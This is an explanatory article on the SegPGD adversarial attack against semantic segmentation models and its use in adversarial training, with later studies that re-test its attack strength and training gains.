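# SegPGD and the survey of adversarial transferability: Jindong Gu's work with the Torr Vision Group

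## What are the two papers about, and who wrote them?

SegPGD is a method for attacking computer vision models that label every pixel of an image. Developers can also use it to train such models to withstand attack. Jindong Gu, Hengshuang Zhao, Volker Tresp and Philip Torr introduced it in *SegPGD* (2022), a paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). Gu and Torr, with ten co-authors, later published *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (2024) in Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), after a preprint in 2023. The survey is about a related weakness in neural networks. An image altered to fool one network often fools another, even one whose inner workings the attacker has never seen.

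Gu received his doctorate from the University of Munich in 2022 with a thesis on the explainability and robustness of image classifiers. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Tresp, his SegPGD co-author, as his adviser. The SegPGD paper lists Gu's affiliations as Munich and the Torr Vision Group at Oxford, and Zhao's as the same Oxford group and the University of Hong Kong.

The Torr Vision Group began in 2005 as the Brookes Vision Group at Oxford Brookes University and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. Torr leads the group, which started in computer vision and now works mainly on AI safety and AI for science. Five of the survey's twelve authors belonged to the group: Gu, Torr, Pau de Jorge, Anjun Hu and Ashkan Khakzar. The other seven (Xiaojun Jia, Wenqian Yu, Xinwei Liu, Avery Ma, Yuan Xun, Zhijiang Li and Xiaochun Cao) worked at universities in Singapore, China and Canada.

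Gu was still at Oxford in June 2026, when his university profile listed him as a Senior Researcher and a member of Torr Vision who also worked part-time at Google as a Faculty Researcher. His Google title varies between sources. A 2025 summer-school biography from the Universidad Católica San Pablo gives it as "Senior Research Scientist" and mentions an earlier spell on the Gemini Safety team at DeepMind. Much of his later work listed in the dblp bibliography concerns the safety of language models and of models that combine text with images.

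### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To a person, an altered photograph usually looks the same as the original. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any single pixel value may change. Without this limit, an attacker could swap in a different picture.

In their SegPGD experiments, Gu and colleagues set the attack's budget at 8/255. A digital image stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a colour image has three of them per pixel, for red, green and blue. Under this budget, the attack can raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the full range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0.

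The budget limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so an attack normally changes most of them. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 values, each with about 17 permitted settings, so the number of different images within the budget has about 37,000 digits. Trial and error would not work with that many possibilities. The gradient, a calculation of how a small change in each value would affect the model's error, makes attacks practical.

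In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. Anyone who downloads an openly published model can do this, as can a developer testing a model before release. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither parameters nor gradients. One option is to send the model many queries and learn from its outputs. The survey covers another, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, without querying the target model they want to fool. They then present the example to the target. If it fools both models, it has transferred. In the SegPGD paper, Gu, Zhao, Tresp and Torr tested this with two well-known segmentation networks, using PSPNet as the surrogate and DeepLabv3 as the target.

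Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to make it give a wrong answer chosen in advance.

Researchers usually measure robustness with white-box attacks, since a model that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand one with less. But an attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, so a score under attack is only an upper limit on the model's real robustness, and a better attack can lower that score later. Gu and colleagues developed SegPGD partly because they thought earlier work had this problem. They argued that it had tested segmentation models much like classifiers, with too few attack steps, and had made them look more robust than they were.

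### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack, and both papers build on it. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model is. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. PGD leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

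xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L has one entry for every value in the image. A positive entry means that raising the value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it would. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same amount, the step size α, in the direction that raises the loss. Clip then pulls back any value that has gone outside the budget or the range of a valid image. The attack starts from the clean image plus random noise within the budget.

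Gu and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255. If a value is 120 in the clean image and the random start puts it at 121, three positive gradients in a row raise it to 123.55, 126.1 and then 128.65. Clipping brings it back to 128, and it stays there until the gradient changes sign, when it drops to 125.45.

So a value can go from its clean setting to the edge of the budget in about four steps. Attackers run 20, 40 or 100 steps because the gradient is only accurate close to the image at which they computed it. Once thousands of values have moved, the best direction for each may have changed, and the later steps correct the earlier ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes one step as large as the whole budget and makes no corrections.

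The word "descent" can mislead because the attack increases the loss, which is mathematically the same as descending the negative of the loss. "Projected" refers to the clipping.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training uses attacks to find inputs on which a model fails, then trains the model on them. At each iteration, the developer runs an attack that changes images to raise the current model's loss, then updates the model's parameters to lower the loss on those images, using their correct labels. Old adversarial examples become less effective as the model changes, so the developer has to keep making new ones.

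Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. An ordinary training update needs only one forward pass, to compute the predictions, and one backward pass, to compute the gradients. If the developer attacks every training image with N steps, each update takes roughly N + 1 times as much computation, which is four times as much for a 3-step attack and eight times for a 7-step attack. A model that normally trains in a day would take more than three months with a 100-step attack. For classifiers, Gu and colleagues cite 3 to 30 times the normal training time overall.

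Training with a single-step attack such as FGSM takes less computation than training with a multi-step attack, but the plain version produces a classifier that resists little besides single-step attacks. This is partly because of gradient masking. The model's gradients point the attack in a useless direction, but adversarial examples still exist within the allowed perturbation size, and a multi-step attack can find them. Researchers have since developed better single-step methods for classifiers. According to the SegPGD paper, these do not carry over well to segmentation, where one step is too little to produce an effective adversarial example.

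Segmentation also makes the problem worse because earlier researchers had needed more than 100 attack steps to fool a segmentation model properly. A developer can run that many steps in a final test, but hardly at every training iteration. An attack that achieved more with each step would help with both, so Gu and his co-authors presented SegPGD as a tool for testing and training.

### Semantic segmentation and mIoU

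Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, whereas an image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. The output is a map with the same height and width as the image. For each pixel, the model computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Gu and colleagues used the standard datasets PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes plus one for the background, and Cityscapes, which has 19 classes of things found in street scenes. They cite self-driving systems and medical image analysis as reasons to care about attacks.

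The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. Suppose the class "person" covers 100 pixels of an image, and the model marks 90 pixels as "person", 60 of them correctly. The intersection is the 60 correct pixels. The union is every pixel that is in the class or marked as "person", which is 100 plus 90, minus the 60 counted twice, or 130. The IoU for the class is 60/130, or about 46 per cent. Both the 40 "person" pixels that the model missed and the 30 that it wrongly added lower the score.

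The mIoU is the average of the IoU scores for each class. Every class counts equally, which matters because classes differ so much in size. If road covers 95 per cent of the pixels in a street scene and people cover the other 5, a model that labels everything "road" gets 95 per cent of the pixels right but misses every person. Its IoU is 95 per cent for road and zero for people, so its mIoU is 47.5 per cent.

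Robustness researchers report a model's score on both clean and attacked images. A PSPNet trained without any defence has an mIoU of 76.64 per cent on clean PASCAL VOC images and 3.37 per cent after 100 steps of PGD.

### The two questions

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier has one answer to change, and raising the loss is a fairly direct way to change it. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker who wants it to get a whole 1,000 by 500 pixel image wrong has to change 500,000 labels with a single perturbation. A perturbation that spoils one pixel's label may not spoil another's. PGD raises the average loss over all pixels, and SegPGD changes how much each pixel counts in that average.

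The survey instead examines when an attack on one model works on another. A gradient computed on a surrogate model is specific to that model, so the target is not guaranteed to fail in the same place, although it often does. Gu and colleagues divide the methods for making transfer more reliable into those that optimise a perturbation directly on one or more surrogates and those that train a separate generative model to produce it.

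In 2021 Gu and his three SegPGD co-authors introduced a method that made adversarial examples for segmentation models transfer much better. Arnab, Miksik and Torr had found in 2018 that such examples transferred poorly across image scales and transformations, and another group had found the same across network architectures. Many took these findings to mean that segmentation models had some natural protection against black-box attacks, and the 2021 method undermined that belief.

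## How does SegPGD attack a segmentation model?

PGD attacks a segmentation model by raising the average loss over all the pixels, but an attacker wants as many wrong labels as possible. Raising the loss on a pixel that is already mislabeled increases the average without helping the attacker.

Cross-entropy makes the mismatch large because it has no upper limit. If the attack has already pushed the probability of a pixel's correct class down to 0.001, the loss there is about 6.9, as much as 65 pixels at 0.9 combined. The gradient also tends to be larger for pixels the attack has already fooled. For a single pixel, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. That is 0.999 for the pixel at 0.001, but only 0.1 for a pixel at 0.9, which the attack still has to fool. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and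 colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that show the same pattern for the gradient over all the class scores.

PGD spends much of each step on pixels that the model already misclassifies. Gu and colleagues attribute the many steps PGD needs on segmentation models to this problem, and they designed SegPGD to correct it.

### The loss and the algorithm

SegPGD splits the pixels into those that the model currently gets right and those that it gets wrong, and weights the two groups differently:

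L = (1/N) · [ (1 − λ) · (sum of losses over correct pixels) + λ · (sum of losses over wrong pixels) ]

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

N is the number of pixels, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The full attack runs like this:

1. Start from the clean image plus random noise, as in PGD.
2. At step t, run the model on the current image to get a predicted class for every pixel.
3. Compare the predictions with the correct labels and split the pixels into a correct group and a wrong group.
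4. Compute λ(t) from the step number.
5. Add up the losses in each group, and combine the two sums using the weights 1 − λ(t) and λ(t).
6. Compute the gradient of this loss and take an ordinary PGD step.
7. Clip the result, then go back to line 2 until the attack has taken T steps.

Without lines 3 to 5, this is ordinary PGD. A SegPGD step takes about as long as a PGD step because the attack has to compute the predictions and losses anyway. The attack splits the pixels again at every step, so a pixel changes group as soon as its prediction switches between right and wrong. The wrong group usually contains some pixels from the start, since a model mislabels some pixels even on clean images.

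With T = 10, λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per step to 0.45. It would reach 1/2 only at step T + 1, after the attack has ended. At that value the two groups would have equal weight and the attack would be the same as PGD, because the sign function discards the overall size of the gradient. SegPGD therefore starts by ignoring the wrong pixels and moves closer to PGD with each step, but never gives a wrong pixel more weight than a correct one. It ends closer to PGD when T is larger. On the last step, a wrong pixel has half the weight of a correct one if T = 3 and 98 per cent if T = 100.

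*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that covers 76 segmentation models and uses SegPGD as one of its attacks, incorrectly says that misclassified pixels have the larger weight towards the end of the attack. Its formula gives these pixels the weight λ, as in the original, so the mistake may be only in the wording. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), which introduced a stronger test called SEA, describes the schedule correctly.

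### An example with one value

Suppose a single value in the image, such as the red level of one pixel, affects the model's output at only four pixels. The model still classifies three of them correctly. The loss at each of these three has a gradient of +0.2 with respect to the value, so raising the value would raise all three losses. The model already misclassifies the fourth pixel, where the loss has a gradient of −0.9.

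PGD adds these up, gets 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and lowers the value. This raises the loss of the pixel that is already wrong and makes the three correct pixels harder to fool. SegPGD weights the two groups first. With T = 10, it gets:

| Step | λ | Correct pixels: (1 − λ) × 0.6 | Wrong pixel: λ × (−0.9) | Sum | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | +0.600 | up |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.450 | −0.225 | +0.225 | up |
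| 9 | 0.40 | 0.360 | −0.360 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.330 | −0.405 | −0.075 | down |

With a step size of 2.55 and a budget of 8, a value that started at its clean setting would reach its upper limit on the fourth step. It would stay there until the tenth step, then drop by 2.55. Under PGD, it would go to its lower limit and stay there.

For simplicity, the example keeps the gradients and the sets of correct and wrong pixels fixed. In a real attack, the gradients would change with the image, and the early upward steps might well make the model misclassify one of the three correct pixels, which would then move to the set of wrong pixels.

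### Why λ has to rise

Gu and colleagues do not keep λ at 0 throughout the attack, because fooled pixels can recover. Every step changes the whole image, and when fooled pixels have no weight, nothing in the loss discourages changes that restore their correct labels. The attack then has to fool those pixels again.

A fixed λ between 0 and 1/2 has a milder version of the same problem. A rising λ suits both the early and late stages of an attack. Few pixels are wrong at first, so the attack can neglect them. Once a successful attack has made nearly all of them wrong, keeping them wrong matters more than changing the few that are still correct.

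Gu and his co-authors tested ways of setting λ on two PSPNet models on PASCAL VOC, one undefended and one adversarially trained with 3-step PGD. They compared equal weights, λ = 0, fixed values of λ such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three rising schedules (linear, exponential and logarithmic). The linear schedule lowered the mIoU further than the equal and fixed weights did. They adopted it for its simplicity and left the search for better schedules to later work. An ablation on one architecture and one dataset is decent evidence for raising λ during the attack, but weaker evidence for this formula.

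In *CosPGD*, which proposes a rival attack, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) call the schedule a heuristic remedy and point out that the weighting loses its effect as λ approaches 1/2. They also object to the hard split between correctly and wrongly classified pixels. On the first step, a pixel just on the correct side of the boundary has a weight of 1 and a pixel just on the wrong side has a weight of 0, even if the model's scores for the two are almost identical. They measured how much the gradient changed between steps on a DeepLabV3 model. The change grew during a SegPGD attack, which could make the attack oscillate, but it was larger under PGD.

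### The convergence analysis

In the abstract of the SegPGD paper, Gu and colleagues say that a "convergence analysis" shows SegPGD creates more effective adversarial examples than PGD in the same number of steps. In optimisation, the term usually means a proof that a method approaches a solution, often with a rate of convergence. Gu and colleagues instead give an argument about the first step, along with curves measured during attacks.

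On the first step λ is 0, so SegPGD uses the whole step on pixels the model classifies correctly. PGD's step also responds to pixels the model already gets wrong. These are mostly natural mistakes, which small changes to the image seldom fix, so they should stay wrong under either attack. SegPGD should therefore cause more wrong pixels than PGD after one step.

This argument is plausible but not proven. The gradient predicts changes in the loss, not changes of label, and a step of fixed size can overshoot, so PGD could still do better on a particular image. The argument also applies only to the first step, because after that the two attacks are perturbing different images. The claim that SegPGD is the better attack therefore depends on the experimental curves, in which it fools a larger share of the pixels than PGD does at the same number of steps.

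A single-step attack is the most direct test of the first-step argument. Gu and his co-authors call this version SegFGSM, and it differs from FGSM only in ignoring pixels that are already misclassified. On a standard PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, FGSM reduced the mIoU to 36.76 per cent and SegFGSM reduced it to 30.80. SegFGSM also did better on adversarially trained models. The text of the paper gives λ = 1 for the single-step case, which would mean attacking only the misclassified pixels. This looks like a slip, because the paper's schedule gives λ = (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and its account of the experiment says that only correctly classified pixels count.

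### How well does the attack work?

For the main tests, Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC and on Cityscapes, each with and without adversarial training, which gave them eight models. They attacked all eight with PGD and SegPGD, using a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 steps. SegPGD lowered mIoU further than PGD did, and in fewer steps. The perturbations from both attacks were invisible.

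A stronger attack can show little advantage on undefended models. On Cityscapes, 100 steps of PGD already reduced the standard PSPNet's mIoU to 0.27 per cent. The difference between PGD and SegPGD is easier to see on models with some resistance. A PSPNet trained on PASCAL VOC with 3-step PGD kept an mIoU of 13.89 per cent after 100 steps of PGD, but only 9.67 per cent after 100 steps of SegPGD. Testing that model with PGD alone would overestimate its robustness by more than 4 percentage points.

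Gu and his co-authors also compared SegPGD with two earlier attacks on segmentation models, using models adversarially trained with 3-step PGD. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of these attacks, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). At each step, DAG uses only the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. The SegPGD paper describes DAG as a special case of SegPGD with λ = 0, apart from minor differences.

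The version of DAG in the SegPGD comparison differs considerably from the original. It is PGD applied only to the correctly classified pixels, which isolates the effect of SegPGD's weighting but provides little evidence about DAG as published. The original DAG assigns every pixel a randomly chosen wrong class, then raises the model's score for that class while lowering its score for the correct one. It sets no fixed limit on the total perturbation, and it stops when no pixel is classified correctly or after 200 steps. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it cut one network's mIoU from 65.49 to 4.09 per cent.

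The other attack was MLAttack, which Gupta and Rahtu published in 2019. It attacks a network's intermediate layers as well as its output. The version in the comparison used three losses and computed a separate gradient for each, so every step needed more computation. Gu and colleagues report that SegPGD was more effective and more efficient than both attacks.

Other researchers have mostly confirmed SegPGD's advantage over PGD. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked a DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC with 100 steps of each method. PGD reduced the mIoU to 6.79 per cent, and SegPGD reduced it to 2.69. They also attacked SegFormer, a newer transformer-based architecture, on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. With perturbations limited to only 2/255, PGD reduced the mIoU to 3.30 per cent after 100 steps, while SegPGD reduced it to 2.91 after 20, which is good support for the claim that SegPGD is more efficient.

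*Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports the opposite order for a DeepLabV3, with an mIoU of 1.08 per cent under PGD, 2.10 under SegPGD and 7.61 under DAG. PGD and SegPGD both left the model almost useless, and a difference this small between them may come from the particular trained model or the code. The SegPGD paper reports 2.85 per cent for its own standard DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC after 100 steps of PGD, less than half of what Agnihotri and colleagues found with the same architecture, dataset, budget and number of steps. These two PGD results differ by about as much as the PGD and SegPGD results did in Agnihotri and colleagues' tests.

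Their tests also showed two weaknesses in SegPGD. With only 3 steps, it made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3, but with 5 or more the order reversed, so a very short SegPGD test can rank models wrongly. The second weakness appeared in individual pictures after 40 steps, where both PGD and SegPGD had changed most of the labels to a class that was present in the picture, and the region where that class belonged was still labeled correctly.

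## Does training with SegPGD make segmentation models robust?

In the SegPGD paper, training with SegPGD gives more robust models than training with PGD, but later tests have mostly failed to reproduce the gain. The training method that performs best under strong attack uses ordinary PGD.

SegPGD-AT splits each batch of training images in half, attacks one half with SegPGD, leaves the other clean, and updates the model to lower the sum of the losses on both halves. Gu and colleagues took this procedure from earlier work and changed only the attack, so the natural comparison is PGD-AT, which uses PGD. Attacking only half the images saves time. With 3 attack steps, training takes roughly 2.5 times as much computation as normal, and with 7 it takes roughly 4.5 times as much.

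### Results in the SegPGD paper

Gu and his co-authors trained each model twice and reported the average. These are the mIoU scores of their PSPNet models after 100 steps of each attack, with the number of training steps in the name:

| Training | VOC, PGD | VOC, SegPGD | Cityscapes, PGD | Cityscapes, SegPGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD3-AT | 13.89 | 9.67 | 3.95 | 1.91 |
| SegPGD3-AT | 14.49 | 10.34 | 13.04 | 8.86 |
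| PGD7-AT | 16.97 | 16.20 | 22.80 | 17.03 |
| SegPGD7-AT | 19.23 | 17.03 | 23.13 | 22.54 |

SegPGD-AT is ahead in every pair, but by very different amounts. On Cityscapes, under a PGD attack, it gains 9 points with 3 training steps and only 0.33 with 7. The 7-step gain is 5.5 points under SegPGD. On VOC, the 7-step gain instead falls from 2.26 points under PGD to 0.83 under SegPGD. With two runs per model and no published spread, a lead of less than a point could easily be chance. SegPGD-AT does somewhat better with DeepLabv3, leading by 1.3 to 8.5 points under 100 steps of PGD.

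The number of attack steps used in training mattered more than the choice of attack. Switching from PGD to SegPGD at 3 steps raised the score of PSPNet on Cityscapes by 9 points, while keeping PGD and increasing the steps from 3 to 7 raised it by 19.

Gu and colleagues also say that SegPGD-AT gives more robust models under every attack they tried, but in their tables PGD-AT wins six of the 56 comparisons between the two. Four of the six involve BIM-ℓ2, an iterative attack that limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each value. On VOC, for example, the PSPNet with PGD3-AT keeps 51.56 per cent under BIM-ℓ2 and the one with SegPGD3-AT keeps 50.17. PGD-AT's margins in the six are small, and SegPGD-AT wins all eight comparisons under 100-step PGD.

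The paper also compares its models with DDC-AT, a 2021 method by Xu, Zhao and Jia that sends pixels through extra branches of the network during training. Zhao is also an author of SegPGD. Gu and his co-authors attacked the released DDC-AT models with 100 steps of PGD. The VOC PSPNet fell to 10.51 per cent, 4 points below SegPGD3-AT. On Cityscapes the two PSPNets were nearly equal, at 12.97 and 13.04 per cent.

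### When a transferred attack beats a direct one

The SegPGD paper also has a black-box test, and its results cast some doubt on the white-box ones. Gu and colleagues attacked a PSPNet trained with PGD3-AT for 100 steps, then gave the resulting images to DeepLabv3 models. The table compares the DeepLabv3 scores with those from a direct 100-step PGD attack:

| DeepLabv3 model | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD | Transferred SegPGD |
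| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, PGD3-AT | 16.91 | 15.98 | 12.38 |
| VOC, SegPGD3-AT | 18.24 | 16.94 | 13.43 |
| Cityscapes, PGD3-AT | 6.74 | 14.28 | 13.32 |
| Cityscapes, SegPGD3-AT | 15.23 | 19.42 | 20.11 |

SegPGD3-AT has the better score in every column. On Cityscapes, the direct attack does more damage than the transferred attacks, as expected, but on VOC the transferred attacks do more.

This should not happen with a good direct attack, because the images built on PSPNet stay within the same budget and a direct attacker could in principle have found them too. If both tables are right, the model's true robustness on VOC is at most 13.43 per cent, and the 18.24 per cent measured with 100 steps of direct PGD was well short of the worst case. This is an inference from the tables, as Gu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. Differences between training runs might explain part of the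 reversal, especially the 1.3 points between direct and transferred PGD.

### A stronger test

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (ECCV 2024), Francesco Croce, Naman Singh and Matthias Hein introduced a stronger direct test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). Like Gu's group, they see the basic problem as cross-entropy giving the most influence to pixels the attack has already fooled. SEA runs three attacks, each replacing cross-entropy with a different loss.

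The first loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It can't exceed about 0.69, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p, the predicted probability of the correct class, approaches zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size ½ · p(1 − p) · ln((1 + p)/p), which is about 0.003 for a pixel at p = 0.001 and 0.034 for one at p = 0.9. The second pixel, which the attack still has to fool, therefore has about ten times the influence of the first, whereas cross-entropy would give the first more influence. The attack also doesn't have to separate correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones.

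Masked cross-entropy, the second loss, ignores misclassified pixels altogether. This is essentially SegPGD with λ fixed at 0.

The third loss targets mIoU. An attacker can't optimise mIoU one image at a time, since the score depends on the whole test set. But the IoU of a class can never be higher than the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, because pixels wrongly assigned to the class only enlarge the union. An attack that lowers this share, averaged over the classes, therefore lowers an upper bound on mIoU. To do this, Croce and his co-authors divide each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training data, so a pixel of a rare class counts for more than one of a common class.

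They also changed the optimiser. SEA uses APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and starts above the real budget. In early experiments, attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. Larger budgets eventually brought accuracy down to zero, so the gradients were evidently useful. SEA therefore spends 30 per cent of its steps at twice the real budget, 30 per cent at 1.5 times and the rest at the real one, clipping the image to the new budget at each reduction. With 300 steps in total, this did better in almost every case than a constant budget or three fresh starts of 100 steps.

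SEA's advantage over SegPGD grew with the perturbation budget when Croce, Singh and Hein tested both attacks on a robust VOC model of their own. At 4/255, the model's mIoU was almost the same under SegPGD (64.8 per cent) and SEA (64.9). It was 41.4 under SegPGD and 34.6 under SEA at 8/255, and 15.8 and 5.5 at 12/255. SEA takes 900 steps in total and SegPGD had 300, but the class-balanced loss alone lowered mIoU to 6.7 at 12/255 with 300 steps.

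The DDC-AT PSPNet on VOC fell to 0 under SEA at 8/255, but SegPGD had already reduced it to 1.3 in the same test, so SEA wasn't needed to show that the model lacked robustness. The SegPGD paper had reported 10.51 per cent for DDC-AT because its test was too weak, and SegPGD3-AT scored only 4 points higher in that test. SegPGD3-AT may still have some robustness, but its score of 14.49 per cent is not reliable evidence of how much.

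### Was Gu's group wrong to reject λ = 0?

Gu and his co-authors had rejected λ = 0 because fooled pixels can return to being classified correctly when the loss excludes them. Croce, Singh and Hein accept that this can happen, but masked cross-entropy was still the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of their 18 combinations of model and budget, and its margins were largest at the larger budgets.

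Their explanation is a conjecture. With a large budget, the attack pushes fooled pixels so far into the wrong class that they rarely become correct again, so it can safely concentrate on the rest. With a small budget, many fooled pixels are only just misclassified, and they can more easily become correct again if the attack ignores them. The Jensen-Shannon loss tends to do better at small budgets because it still gives those pixels some weight. Gu's group compared the schedules on mIoU, at a single budget and with a different optimiser, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict.

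The comparison was also somewhat unfair to SegPGD. Its code had not been released, so Croce and his co-authors reimplemented it from the paper. They ran it with a fixed step size and a constant budget, but ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. They tuned SegPGD's step size at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated it to 12/255, where SegPGD looks worst on the robust VOC model.

### The same optimiser for every attack

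In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues removed this disadvantage. They ran each of six losses for 300 steps, using APGD and the shrinking budget, on 21 combinations of model and budget. On the robust VOC model at 12/255, SegPGD reduced the mIoU to 11.6 instead of 15.8, so the optimiser seems to account for about 4 of the 10 points that had separated SegPGD from SEA.

| Attack | Average rank, pixel accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
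| --- | --- | --- |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

SegPGD comes fifth on pixel accuracy and fourth on mIoU. Plain cross-entropy is far behind on both, which supports the main claim Gu's group made for SegPGD as an attack. Masked cross-entropy beats SegPGD on average, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain masked cross-entropy's success in the SEA tests. SegPGD did better on the robust VOC model at smaller budgets, where it tied for the lowest mIoU at 4/255 and was 0.1 above the lowest at 8/255.

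CosPGD, a rival attack from Agnihotri and colleagues, weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the model's output and the correct answer. The weight falls smoothly as the model becomes more confident in a wrong class. In their own tests on a SegFormer, CosPGD beat SegPGD at every budget and number of steps. Croce, Singh and Hein found the reverse: SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy further in all 18 of their cases. But CosPGD was again stronger when both attacks used the same optimiser. Which attack is stronger evidently depends on how researchers run them.

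TsallisPGD, the new attack, multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1 − q) and raises q from −2 to 1 during the attack. The factor starts at p³, which is 0.73 for a pixel with p = 0.9 and one billionth for a pixel with p = 0.001. By the end it is 1 for every pixel, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. SegPGD follows a similar schedule but weights pixels only by whether they are classified correctly. Matyasko and colleagues left SEA's class-balanced loss out of their comparison. That loss had lowered mIoU to 6.7 on the robust VOC model at 12/255, compared with 9.7 for TsallisPGD, so TsallisPGD may not be the best choice for an attacker who wants to lower mIoU at a large budget.

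### Later tests of SegPGD-AT

Croce and his co-authors could not run SEA on the SegPGD-AT models because Gu's group had not released them. They instead quoted the SegPGD paper's figure of 17.0 per cent for SegPGD7-AT under the paper's own attack, and warned that it could be an overestimate.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) did test SegPGD-AT, and found no robustness in models trained with it, DDC-AT or PGD-AT. On clean images, these models scored about the same as normally trained ones, except that SegPGD-AT did slightly worse on VOC. Versions trained entirely on adversarial examples also resembled one another, and the study concluded that the share of adversarial examples in the training data matters most. If that is right, the clean half of each batch hurt SegPGD-AT more than any weakness in the attack did.

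Two years later, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared SegPGD-AT with PGD-AT on the same two architectures and datasets as the original paper. Against a 20-step PGD attack, SegPGD-AT did worse in seven of eight comparisons. It did better only for PSPNet on Cityscapes with 3 attack steps during training, where the gain was under 2 points, compared with the 9 points Gu's group had found. With 7 steps, the same model scored almost 5 points lower with SegPGD-AT than with PGD-AT.

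The training set-up must have differed from the original, since the SegPGD3-AT PSPNet scored 65.66 per cent on clean VOC images, compared with 75.38 per cent in the SegPGD paper. Song and colleagues were also promoting their own method. I would still expect a real advantage for SegPGD-AT to appear in more than one of the eight comparisons.

Their own attack, EroSeg, begins with pixels that the model classifies correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, and gradually adds the more confident ones. TsallisPGD does nearly the opposite, starting with confident pixels. Training with EroSeg gave the best score under every attack they used. The models trained with 7-step EroSeg scored 21 to 27 per cent under 20-step PGD. But 20 steps is a short test. In the SegPGD paper, the Cityscapes PSPNet trained with PGD3-AT scored 17.3 per cent after 20 steps and 3.95 per cent after 100.

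### Starting from a robust classifier

A newer architecture doesn't by itself make a segmentation model robust. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, almost all of the 76 models failed completely under 20-step attacks at 8/255.

Croce, Singh and Hein got much better results by changing where training starts. A segmentation model has a backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, and developers usually take it from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Croce and his co-authors used a classifier that had already gone through adversarial training. They then trained the whole segmentation model with PGD at 4/255. They call this PIR-AT. Their VOC models, which pair an architecture called UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, had these scores under SEA at 8/255:

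| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs (passes through the data) | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 16.6 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 35.1 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 34.6 |

With 5 attack steps, robust initialization worked about as well as six times more training. The 34.6 per cent model still scored 75.2 on clean images, compared with 77.2 for an undefended model.

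Croce and his co-authors also tried training with their new attack losses and found no improvement over cross-entropy. This counts against the reasoning behind SegPGD-AT, that a more effective attack would be better for training. They did expect this result for the Jensen-Shannon loss, because its gradient vanishes on badly misclassified pixels, which an attacker can ignore but a model in training needs to learn from.

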